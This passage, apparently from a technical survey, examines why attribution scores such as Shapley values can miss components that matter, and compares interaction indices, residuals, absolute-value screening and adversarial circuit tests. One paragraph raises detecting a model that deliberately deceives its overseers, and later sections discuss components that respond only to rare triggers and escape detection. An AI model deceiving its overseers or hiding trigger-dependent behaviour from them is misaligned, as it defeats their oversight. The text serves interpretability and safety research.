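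specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the scores and answers "rising" with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. By this standard, no way of using the scores does better than guessing.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline must give some probability to feature values outside the neighborhood under study. This is nearly always true, because one training example with a distant value is enough, as is an all-black reference image. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that have the local behavior in question and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks can represent such functions exactly if the local behavior is also piecewise linear. Linear models do not satisfy the second assumption, and the common attribution methods do recover their behavior.

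### Changing the model where nobody is looking

The proof keeps the model fixed near x and changes it further away until the score takes whatever value is wanted. An example with one feature shows how. Let x = 0 and δ = 0.2, and let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1. Compare two models:

- The flat model outputs 0 everywhere up to 0.2, and from there changes with slope β.
- The steep model outputs −1 up to −0.2, climbs in a straight line to +1 at 0.2, and from there changes with slope β.

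Both models output 0 at x = 0 and average 0.16β over the baseline, so by the formula above both score −0.16β. If β is 0, both score zero, although one does not respond to the feature at all near x and the other swings from −1 to +1. If β is −6.25, both score 1. Since β can be any number, either model can have any score.

The theorem also supports the claim that a high score is no better than a zero as evidence of local dependence, because the flat model can have a high score too.

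Bilodeau and colleagues trace the failure to completeness and to the baseline. Completeness makes the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input x and its output at the baseline, and the baseline makes the scores depend on the model's behavior far from x. The scores are correct about that difference, but people use them to judge how the model behaves near x.

A plain gradient has no baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough neighborhood, a test based on the gradient always distinguishes a nearly flat model from one that is clearly not flat. Over wider neighborhoods the gradient can fail too, so they recommend evaluating the model at many nearby points. This always works with enough evaluations, but the number needed quickly becomes large. In their example, the goal is to detect whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output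 by more than 1%. For a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, this takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for a 90% chance of detection.

### Simple polynomials and eight datasets

A worst case over a rich class of models may say little about typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n fixed and a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and asked how often the sign of the score at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope there. The answer is between a quarter and a half of the time, if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline lies between ½ and 1. (Their proof also takes the average of X to be zero.)

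To see where the errors come from, let n = 2 and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The score is then 0.36a − 1, and the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, the slope is positive but the score is negative. A standard normal variable falls in that range about 31% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets: five tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image collections. For each dataset they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and computed scores for 20 test examples. One task was to say whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The other, which is closer to the inference in the clinical-trial study, was to say whether the output was sensitive to a feature, meaning that it varied unusually much when the feature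 moved by up to 10% of its range. They classified the output as sensitive to a feature if the absolute value of the feature's score exceeded a threshold, and they tried 40 thresholds.

Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On image data, every method was comparable to guessing.

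The results on tabular data are stronger evidence against averaging than the results on images. On tabular data, a simpler method, the gradient, could sometimes find the dependence while the averaging methods mostly could not, so averaging lost information that was available. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, the gradient failed too, so those experiments show that the task is hard but not that averaging caused the failure.

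### Relevance as a logical property

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values by checking them against a definition of when a feature matters to a prediction. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

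Equivalently, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that can change the prediction when allowed to vary while the other features stay fixed. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to guarantee the prediction or to change it.

An especially small example is in Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. The model has two features, each 0 or 1:

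| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1,1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output, but fixing x₂ at 1 does not. So {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set, which makes x₁ relevant and x₂ irrelevant.

For the Shapley values, let v(S) again be the average output when the features in S are fixed at their values and the others vary freely. The average is ¾ with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 5/4 with x₂ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x₁ raises the average by ¼ when nothing else is fixed and lowers it by ¼ when x₂ is already fixed. Each case has weight ½, so the Shapley value of x₁ is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. Fixing x₂, the irrelevant feature, raises the average by ½ when nothing else is fixed and leaves it unchanged when x₁ is already fixed, so x₂ scores ¼ and receives all the credit.

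The example can be generalized by setting the outputs in the first two rows to 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. Then x₁ scores zero for every α and x₂ scores α, so the misleading score can be arbitrarily large. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* gives a continuous model, with a bounded rate of change, in which the relevant feature still scores zero, so the problem does not depend on jumps in the output.

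The score of ¼ for x₂ is defensible, because x₂ affects the output when x₁ is 0 and the Shapley value averages over such inputs by design. This argument does not justify the score of zero for x₁. At the input (1,1), changing x₁ to 0 moves the output from 1 to 3/2, while changing x₂ has no effect.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no variables at all 16 inputs. For 11.9% of the functions, a relevant feature had a Shapley value of exactly zero on at least one input. They counted 43,008 such cases among about a million combinations of function and input, so at most roughly 4% of combinations had such a zero. In a second paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that functions with misleading scores exist for any number of features above two or three, but they did not establish what share of all functions have such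 scores.

### Do trained models behave like the counterexamples?

An obvious objection is that the impossibility theorem covers every model in a rich class, while training produces only some of them. Nobody trains a model by choosing its behavior on distant inputs to make a score misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves open whether structure from the data or the learning algorithm helps attribution methods in practice, which is partly why they ran their experiments on trained networks.

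Huang and Marques-Silva have evidence on both sides. They trained decision trees on six small datasets with six to ten features and computed exact Shapley values for all 3,200 possible inputs. No relevant feature scored exactly zero, whereas such zeros appear in nearly 12% of arbitrary four-variable functions. This difference favors the defenders.

Discarding only the features that scored exactly zero would have been safe with these trees. But analysts of large networks discard the bottom of the ranking, which would often have removed a relevant feature. On five of the six datasets, between 25% and 59% of inputs had a relevant feature among the two or three lowest scores while some irrelevant feature scored higher. For one input with nine features, the six lowest-scoring features were all relevant, and two of the top three were irrelevant.

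These models are very small, and logical relevance is a demanding standard, since a feature can count as relevant because of a single unusual combination of the other features. How often effects cancel in trained language models has to be measured.

### Choosing a different value function

A second reply is that the problem lies in the value function v(S), not the Shapley formula. Sarpong and Commey distinguish several choices of v(S). The marginal version fills in the absent features independently of those present. The conditional version fills them in with values that tend to occur alongside the present ones. The two versions give the same result only if the features are independent.

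The choice between the marginal and conditional versions can decide whether a score is zero. Suppose the output equals x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, with both equally likely to be 0 or 1. At the input (1,1), the marginal version gives x₁ a score of ½ and x₂ a score of 0. In the conditional version, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so each feature scores ¼. A zero therefore depends on both the model and the convention for filling in missing features. The impossibility theorem covers the marginal version. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but have not proved it.

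Switching to another standard attribution method is less likely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms lead methods to give similar attributions, so when two such methods agree on a zero, the second confirms the first less than it seems to.

The corrected scores mentioned earlier come from a more radical change. Marques-Silva and colleagues set v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions can't cancel. In the two-feature example, v is 1 for sets that contain x₁ and 0 otherwise, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0, as the logical definition requires.

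These scores are hard to compute because establishing that a set of features is sufficient requires considering every input that agrees with the current one on that set. Huang and Marques-Silva had earlier given a reason to expect that any corrected score would be hard to compute. For one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would determine relevance, so it cannot be easy to compute for these circuits unless P = NP.

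Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore make two approximations. They call a set sufficient if no input in a sample contradicts it, and they estimate the Shapley value from randomly chosen orders of the features. The correction removes sign cancellation but not dilution. An irrelevant feature still always gets an estimate of zero, but they acknowledge that a relevant feature may get zero as well if none of the sampled orders includes a coalition where it makes the difference.

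The corrected scores also rank features differently in practice. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* compares the top-ranked features under the corrected and uncorrected scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.84 for a dataset with four features and 0 for images of handwritten digits. Both sets of scores were estimates, so some of the disagreement may come from estimation error rather than the value function.

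### Zeros at many inputs

The strongest reply to the critics is to keep ordinary Shapley values but consider them across many inputs. The theorem and the logical counterexamples concern the score at one input, but in practice people often average the absolute scores over many inputs and discard features whose average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, asked whether this is sound.

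A Shapley value of zero, as usually computed, does not show that a function ignores a feature. One counterexample is a function of two features with data that lie on a ring. The function clearly depends on the first feature, yet that feature's Shapley value is zero at every point of the ring. The construction resembles the one in the impossibility theorem. Computing the scores requires combinations of feature values that never occur together in the data, and the function's values at those combinations can be chosen to make the scores zero.

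The remedy is to compute scores at those combinations too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended distribution, in which each feature has the same range of values as in the data but varies independently of the others. They prove that a feature's Shapley value is zero at every point this distribution can produce if and only if the function does not depend on the feature there. So the converse of the dummy axiom, which fails at a single input, holds for all these inputs together. An analyst can sample from the extended distribution just by shuffling each column of the data table separately.

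The earlier examples fit this result. With β = 0, the steep model scores zero at x = 0, but its average absolute score over the baseline is 0.9. The flat model scores zero everywhere. In the two-feature table, x₁ scores zero at (1,1) and (0,1), but ½ at (1,0) and −½ at (0,0), so its average absolute score is ¼. The absolute values are needed here because the signed scores average to zero.

In practice, scores are small but not exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the output lies between 0 and 1 and a feature's average absolute score over the extended distribution is ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the original with an average squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and an average score of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, so the typical error is at most 0.1.

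### From input features to components

None of these results was proved for attention heads or neurons. The most direct way to transfer them is to pick one layer of a network and treat its activations as the input features of the later layers. The formulas for Shapley values and integrated gradients then apply unchanged. The later layers are themselves a neural network, so the functions they might compute form a rich class, and a baseline taken from other prompts will usually include activations far from the current one. Under those conditions the impossibility theorem applies to the activations, so their scores alone cannot show whether the output responds to a small change in one of them.

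Components in different layers need more care, because changing an early head also changes what later heads compute. Bilodeau and colleagues do not cover that case. Sign cancellation applies to components directly, because the XOR example is already a pair of them.

The theorem also leaves out much of what interpretability researchers do. It covers only complete and linear methods, and patching one component at a time is not complete. In the OR pair, for example, removing either component alone has no effect, although removing both changes the output by 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to verifying components by patching, or to learned rankings such as Matryoshka attribution. It also concerns only what follows from the scores alone, whereas analysts can rerun the network and are limited instead by the number of components and contexts to test.

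The positive result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues transfers less well. Its guarantee applies to activations shuffled independently across prompts, which put the network into states it may never enter in normal use. The bound also grows with the square of the number of components. For ten features, an average score of 0.0001 was enough to bring the squared error below 0.01. For 1,000 components, the average score would have to be 0.00000001, which is far below the noise in any sampled estimate. And because the bound limits only an average, effects in rare states can still be large.

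## The case for measuring interactions and changing the average

In most of the counterexamples so far, the component that scores zero makes marginal contributions that are far from zero but average to zero. Some researchers conclude that the problem is how these contributions are summarized, and that analysts can recover much of the lost information. They can score pairs and larger groups of components as well as single ones, or replace the signed mean with a statistic in which opposite effects do not cancel.

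MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris argue in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (2023) that an analyst who does not measure interactions is assuming they are zero. They also suggest that measuring interactions might help detect a model that is deliberately deceiving its overseers. Suppose developers have measured attributions on inputs where people supervised the model closely, and the scores are slightly different in deployment. A small shift in the scores of single components is hard to interpret, but an interaction between components that did not interact before is a qualitative change.

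### Scoring a pair

The basic quantity is the discrete derivative of two components i and j at a coalition T that contains neither of them:

Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The interaction between i and j equals the marginal contribution of i when j is present minus its marginal contribution when j is absent, so it is zero if j doesn't change what i adds. For the XOR pair, f(a,b) = a + b − 2ab, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR pair and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the AND pair.

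In a larger network the derivative can be different for every T. The Shapley interaction index, for which Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, supplied the axioms, averages it:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼv(T),

where the sum runs over all coalitions T without i and j. As with the Shapley value, there is a simple reading. Glue i and j together into one player, switch the players on in random order, and take the derivative at the moment when the glued pair comes on. With two components, the only possible T is the empty coalition, which has weight 1. The index of the XOR pair is therefore −2, although both components have a Shapley value of zero.

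In *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) rewrite a component's Shapley value as its effect on the empty coalition plus a weighted sum of its interactions with the other components. For component a in the XOR pair, this is 1 + ½(−2) = 0. The individual effect and the interaction have opposite signs and cancel in the single score, but reporting the two separately keeps both visible.

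Interactions are easy to find in models of ordinary data. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, the introduction to shapiq, a software library for computing these scores, explains a predicted house price of $454,000 near San Francisco. Longitude has a large effect of its own because it indicates how close a house is to the ocean. Latitude has almost no effect of its own, and nearly all its contribution comes from its interaction with longitude. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) reports strong interactions in a network that rates movie reviews. For a review saying that fans of the whodunit "won't be disappointed", the interaction created by the negation amounted to 0.778 of the total change in the output.

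### Sharing out the effects of larger groups

The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy completeness. In the XOR pair, the two Shapley values and the interaction add up to −2, while the output on the input minus the output on the baseline is 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index so that the scores add up to this difference. The analyst first chooses the order, which is the largest group size to score. At order 2, a single component's score is its effect when added to the empty coalition. A pair's score is the expected discrete derivative at the set of components that come on before both members in a random sequence. For the XOR pair, the scores are 1, 1 and −2, which add up to 0.

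*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) starts from a different property of the Shapley value, that it solves a regression problem. Its index scores single components and pairs so that, for every coalition, the scores of the components and pairs inside it sum as closely as possible to the coalition's value. It fits these scores by weighted least squares and requires an exact fit for the empty and full coalitions. For the XOR pair, this also gives 1 for each component and −2 for the pair.

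At order 2, all three indices score a pair by a weighted average of its discrete derivative, but with different weights. The Shapley interaction index gives each coalition size the same total weight, Shapley-Taylor favors small coalitions, and Faith-Shap favors medium-sized ones. The choice of index matters because, as noted earlier, networks hardly work when only a small coalition is active.

The indices also differ on an effect that needs three components. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ with all three components active. Shapley-Taylor gives each component 1 and each pair c/3, which adds up to the correct total of 3 + c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, so the three pairs together receive 1.5 times the effect they are meant to share. Faith-Shap at order 2 also gives each pair c/2, but it lowers each single score to 1 − c/6 to keep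 the total at 3 + c.

Favoring small coalitions can hide both individual contributions and interactions. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people who can start a task only if at least two take part. Each participant contributes 1, but every pair loses p through poor cooperation, so a group of size s ≥ 2 produces s − p·s(s − 1)/2. With p = 0.2, five people produce 3 and all eleven produce 0. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives zero to every person and every pair. Each person's score is zero because a person alone produces nothing, and the pair scores must then be zero by completeness and symmetry. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the true figures of 1 and −0.2.

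### Interactions can cancel too

An interaction index still averages signed values over coalitions, so positive and negative interactions can cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues show this with a majority vote, where the output is 1 when at least two of three components are active. When the third component is absent, a pair has a discrete derivative of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, because both members are needed. When the third is present, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either member is enough. The Shapley interaction index weights the two cases equally, so every pair scores zero.

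In the majority vote, each component scores ⅓ on its own, so an analyst would still notice the components. A small change makes these single scores zero too. Let the output be 0 with no component active, +1 with one, −1 with two and 0 with all three. A component's marginal contributions are then +1, −2 and +1 as the coalition grows, and each coalition size has weight ⅓, so the component's Shapley value is zero. The discrete derivative of a pair is −3 without the third component and +3 with it, so the pair's index is also zero. Only the score for all three together is nonzero, at 6. Pair scores can therefore cancel just as single scores can, and an analyst who stops at groups of a given size is assuming that nothing important cancels there.

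### Shapley residuals

A different remedy is to keep the single score and attach a warning to it. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need with an invented admissions rule. Gender g and department d each take the value 1 or −1, with g = −1 for men. The rule computes g + d − 2gd and admits the applicant if the result is positive, which happens only when g and d have different signs. A woman who applies to department 1 gets a result of 0, so the rule rejects her, although it would admit a man who applied to the same department.

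If both features vary independently around an average of zero, the expected result is 0 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only gender fixed, 1 with only the department fixed, and 0 with both fixed. These are the four values of the XOR pair, so both features have a Shapley value of zero. An auditor who relied on these scores would conclude that gender played no part in the rejection.

The residual measures how far a component is from adding the same amount to every coalition. The coalitions can be treated as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ by one component. Each edge that adds component i has i's marginal contribution as its value, and every other edge has the value 0. A least-squares fit then assigns a number to each corner, starting with 0 for the empty coalition, so that the differences between neighboring corners match the edge values as closely as possible.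 The number at the full coalition is the Shapley value of i, and the residual is the mismatch that remains on the edges.

For component a of the XOR pair, the edge values are +1, −1, 0 and 0. The best corner numbers are 0 for the empty coalition, ½ for each component alone and 0 for both together. The Shapley value is therefore 0, and each of the four edges is off by ½. The residual vector has length 1, which shows that the zero is an average of unequal terms.

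Kumar and colleagues prove that a component's residual is zero if and only if the component adds the same amount to every coalition. That amount is then its Shapley value. A component whose score and residual are both zero therefore adds nothing to any coalition. A zero score alone does not guarantee this, because the converse of the dummy axiom does not hold. The conclusion applies only to the input and baseline the analyst used.

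They also found cancellation in a trained model, a small decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. At hour 10 with a light reading of 320, the reading raises the predicted probability of occupancy by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The Shapley value for light is the average of these two effects, −0.04. A cluster of test cases had scores near zero with large residuals. The tree predicts well, so this kind of cancellation doesn't require a contrived or badly trained model. The calculation requires the value of every coalition, which limits it to 20 or 30 components.

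### The three-way XOR

Pair scores have a more basic limit, which *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates with three bits. The output is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Missing bits are filled in by fair coin flips, so if any bit is missing, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This makes v(S) = ½ for every coalition except the full one, whose value is 0 or 1. One or two bits therefore have no effect on the value unless all three are present.

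Their first theorem sorts the common indices by how they score this example. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair ¼ when the output is 1 and −¼ when it is 0. A reader would take this for a moderate interaction between two bits, but the effect belongs to all three. The indices they call faithful, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give every pair exactly zero and the triple ±½, provided the analyst computes them to order 3 or higher. If the analyst stops at order 2, these indices must assign the effect to smaller groups, and each pair gets ±1/6 from Shapley-Taylor and ±¼ from Faith-Shap.

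Pair scores either miss a three-way effect or spread it over pairs that do nothing by themselves. Averaging the spread-out scores over inputs with their signs kept would also cancel them out, because the two outputs are equally common. Aghilar and colleagues say the theorem describes an exact failure in this example, not a general impossibility.

Their proposed replacement describes each component with three numbers instead of one. Let L(C) be the model's loss when only coalition C is active. The gain from component i in that coalition is L(C) − L(C ∪ {i}), the amount by which adding i reduces the loss. Then:

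- The unique part U is the smallest gain over all coalitions.
- The redundant part R is the gain on the empty coalition minus U, so it is large if i helps on its own but other components can make it unnecessary.
- The synergistic part S is the largest gain minus the gain on the empty coalition, so it is large if i helps much more in company.

The three parts add up to the largest gain. For the small examples, with squared error as the loss and the network's own output on the input as the target, they come out as follows:

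| Example | Discrete derivative of a pair | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR pair | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| OR pair | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND pair | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-way XOR | 0, or ±½ if the third bit is present | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The XOR and OR pairs both have negative derivatives, which analysts commonly read as redundancy. The three-part profile shows that only the OR pair is redundant. Either member of the XOR pair does damage when active alone, but activating the other as well undoes that damage.

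The profile relies on extremes, which are hard to estimate. If an analyst samples only some of the coalitions, the smallest gain found can only err by being too high, and the largest by being too low, apart from noise in each measurement. Sampling can therefore show that a component matters in some coalition but can't show that it matters in none. Aghilar and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on ten attention heads of GPT-2 by running all 1,024 coalitions.

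### Absolute values and the Morris method

Engineers met the same problem with large simulation models. In 1991 Max Morris proposed a way to find the few inputs that matter among many, using relatively few model runs. The analyst picks random starting points, changes one input at a time by a step Δ, and divides the change in the output by Δ. The result is an elementary effect, and the average of an input's elementary effects measures its overall importance. Each starting point begins a path through the input space that changes every input once, so r paths with d inputs take r(d + 1) runs. The documentation of UQpy, a software library for this kind of analysis, recommends between 5 and 50 paths.

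The signed average fails for inputs that push the output up in one region and down in another. Suppose the output is (x − 5)², and the analyst raises x by 1 from each of the starting points 0, 1, …, 9. The elementary effects are −9, −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Their average is zero, so the method would dismiss the only input the output depends on. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) replaced the average with the average of the absolute values, which here is 5.

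The precedent is encouraging because the repair needed no extra runs, and it carries over directly to coalitions. An analyst who estimates Shapley values from random orders already has a list of marginal contributions for each component, and can average their absolute values as well as the contributions themselves. Kramár and colleagues did the equivalent over prompts in AtP\*. However, an average of absolute contributions does not identify the other component involved or show whether the component causes an output or prevents it. *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties* (Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni, 2009) later introduced a screening method for such models. With enough samples, the method's runs also give accurate estimates of variance-based measures, which divide the output's variation among the inputs.

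Chang and colleagues object that taking the absolute value of an attribution is a heuristic without theoretical justification. The objection is fair when the analyst takes the absolute value after averaging, since a score that has cancelled to zero stays at zero. But if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging, the result is zero only if the component makes no difference to any coalition.

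Chang and colleagues' own alternative adds a component's positive interactions to its effect on the empty coalition and drops the negative ones. Each component in the XOR pair then scores 1. But a component that only suppresses harmful output scores zero. Suppose component b causes a harmful output of 1 when it is active alone, and component a does nothing except prevent this, so the output is 0 whenever a is active. Component a has no effect on the empty coalition, and the rule drops its only interaction, which is −1. By design, a zero under this rule means that a component cannot increase the output. Chang and colleagues recognize that dropping negative interactions can mislead when decreases in the output matter, as they do here.

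### The minimum and redundancy

Besides the average, an analyst could report the largest or the smallest of a component's contributions. For single components in five small examples, the candidates give:

| Component | Mean | Mean absolute value | Largest absolute value | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the XOR pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Member of the OR pair | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Brake on another component | −½ | ½ | 1 | −1 |
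| One of 100 components that must act together | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1 | 0 |
| Component that never does anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest absolute value separates the inert component from all the others by a wide margin. The mean absolute value also separates it, but only narrowly from the component that needs 99 partners, because averaging dilutes that component's one large effect. The minimum is zero for the inert component and for two components that can matter a great deal, so it doesn't distinguish them.

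*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses the minimum for a different purpose, which is to select features for a statistical model and discard any that add nothing once the others are available. In one example, X₁ influences X₂, which influences X₃, which influences the outcome. The Shapley values of the three features are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6 respectively, but X₁ and X₂ are unnecessary once X₃ is known, because they affect the outcome only through it. The smallest contribution is zero for both X₁ and X₂ and 1 for X₃, so the minimum selects only X₃.

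This works under a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. If a component adds nothing to a coalition S, it must also add nothing to any larger coalition that contains S. Under this condition, a component's smallest contribution is zero exactly when it adds nothing to the coalition of all the other components. Contributions can't be negative in their statistical setting, because the best predictor can ignore a feature. If the condition held, a safety analyst who found one small coalition where a component adds nothing could conclude that it adds nothing to any larger coalition containing that one.

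The dangerous examples violate this condition. In the AND pair, a adds nothing to the empty coalition and adds 1 once b is present. In the three-way XOR, a bit adds nothing until the other two are present. Zheng and Raskutti prove the condition for feature selection by assuming that the outcome does not cause any of the features and that no statistical independence results from accidental cancellation. The second assumption, called faithfulness, rules out cases like the XOR of fair coin flips, so the proof does not cover the cancellation at issue here. They add that near-cancellations often break faithfulness in finite samples, and offer a looser test that requires a component to contribute in only some of the sampled orders.

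Zheng and Raskutti also extend the framework to attention heads, circuits and the features that sparse autoencoders learn (directions in a model's activations, few of which are active at a time). Whether null monotonicity holds for these components depends on how the network is built. They consider it plausible if the components are modular or their effects are nearly additive. They warn that it may fail if circuits are strongly redundant, interact nonlinearly or reorganize after an ablation, as the backup heads described earlier do.

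Even when null monotonicity holds, a minimum of zero shows that a component is redundant, not that it is harmless. The OR pair satisfies this condition. Each component can cause the harmful output alone, but each has a minimum of zero because it adds nothing when the other is active. An analyst who set aside every component with a minimum of zero would miss both causes of the harm.

### What a search for interactions costs

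1,000 attention heads form 499,500 pairs, as mentioned earlier, and 166,167,000 triples. Measuring one discrete derivative of a pair in one coalition takes four runs of the model. Measuring every pair in ten coalitions would take about 20 million runs for a single prompt, if the analyst does not reuse runs between pairs. Triples would require eight runs per coalition, and there are over three hundred times as many triples as pairs.

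To check a chosen set of components for interactions, MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating them one at a time, then all together, and comparing the joint change in the output with the sum of the separate changes. For the XOR pair, the separate changes are +1 and +1, but the joint change is 0. For the OR pair, the separate changes are both 0, but the joint change is −1. Both mismatches reveal an interaction. For 100 heads, the check takes 102 runs, including one of the intact model, while testing every pair would take thousands. It does not show which heads interact, and if the joint change equals the sum, the interactions may be absent or may cancel out.

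Researchers usually keep the number of scores manageable by limiting the interaction order, and shapiq lets users set the maximum. But for 1,000 heads, a limit of 2 still leaves half a million scores to estimate, and the three-way XOR example shows that these scores can miss effects above the limit.

Another shortcut is to look for interactions only among components that already have high individual scores. For their two text models, Dhamdhere and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose a small set of influential words, then computed interactions within that set. This is reasonable for explaining a prediction, but not for finding components that matter despite their low scores. Both members of the XOR pair score zero under integrated gradients, so the search would leave them out.

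More recent methods, such as SPEX and ProxySPEX (both 2025), need fewer runs because they assume sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible interactions are large. A simplified case shows how this helps. Suppose that exactly one pair among 1,000 components interacts, all other effects add up, and measurements have no noise. The analyst measures the 1,000 single effects, then ablates a random half of the components together and checks whether the joint change equals the sum of the single ones. The two differ only if the half contains both members of the pair. Over repeated tests, different pairs fall inside different sets of random halves, so about 40 tests identify the right pair roughly 98% of the time. With the single ablations and the intact run, that makes about 1,040 runs, instead of the half million or so needed to test every pair.

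The saving depends entirely on the assumption that few components interact. If thousands of weak interactions exist alongside the one that matters, nearly every test will show a mismatch, and the analyst will need many more tests to tell the interactions apart. Ablating half of a network also damages it so badly that components may interact in ways they never would in normal use. Ablating smaller groups does less damage, but each test is less likely to include both members of the interacting pair.

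Some searches reduce computation further by examining a triple only if its pairs or single members already show an effect. In the three-way XOR, the pairs show no effect while the third bit is missing, so such a search would never reach the triple. Assuming only that interactions are sparse would not exclude it, because there is only one interaction to find.

None of these scores can detect a component that responds only to a rare trigger if the analyst's prompts don't include that trigger. On those prompts, the component's marginal contribution is zero in every coalition, so its interactions, residual and largest absolute value are also zero.

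## The case for testing rare and worst cases instead

No summary of ordinary prompts can show what a component does on rare harmful ones, so some researchers look for the rare cases directly or try to estimate how often they occur.

### Where a circuit and the model disagree most

If a circuit and the full model give different outputs on some input, something outside the circuit probably matters there. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes this comparison for three published circuits. One completes the familiar prompts about two names. The docstring circuit predicts which parameter Python documentation will describe next. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", where the model should choose a number above 32.

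For each task, they drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and combined them into a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the clean prompt, replaced every contribution from outside the circuit with its value on the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. They examined both the mean divergence and the pairs with the largest divergence.

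| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model is almost certain of a word, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 0.7%. A divergence of 14.6 means a probability of less than one in a million.

The worst input for the two-name circuit looks harmless: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicts "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction is "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active around romantic objects. The dataset has only eight objects, so others might produce worse failures. The greater-than circuit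 did much better, and its top prediction matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs.

Some of these failures come from the test itself. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs share one corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit usually predicts "file" although the clean prompt doesn't contain it. The replacement activations inserted false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The original circuit studies used more closely matched pairs, for example with the same place and object in both prompts. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso matched the pairs this way, the mean divergence of the two-name circuit fell from 5.15 to 0.59.

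However, the rare failures still occurred with matched pairs. The worst matched pair for the two-name circuit was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, which puts its divergence near 9. The worst case was about fifteen times the mean with matched pairs, compared with about three times with mismatched pairs, so the average is a worse guide to the extremes in the more realistic test.

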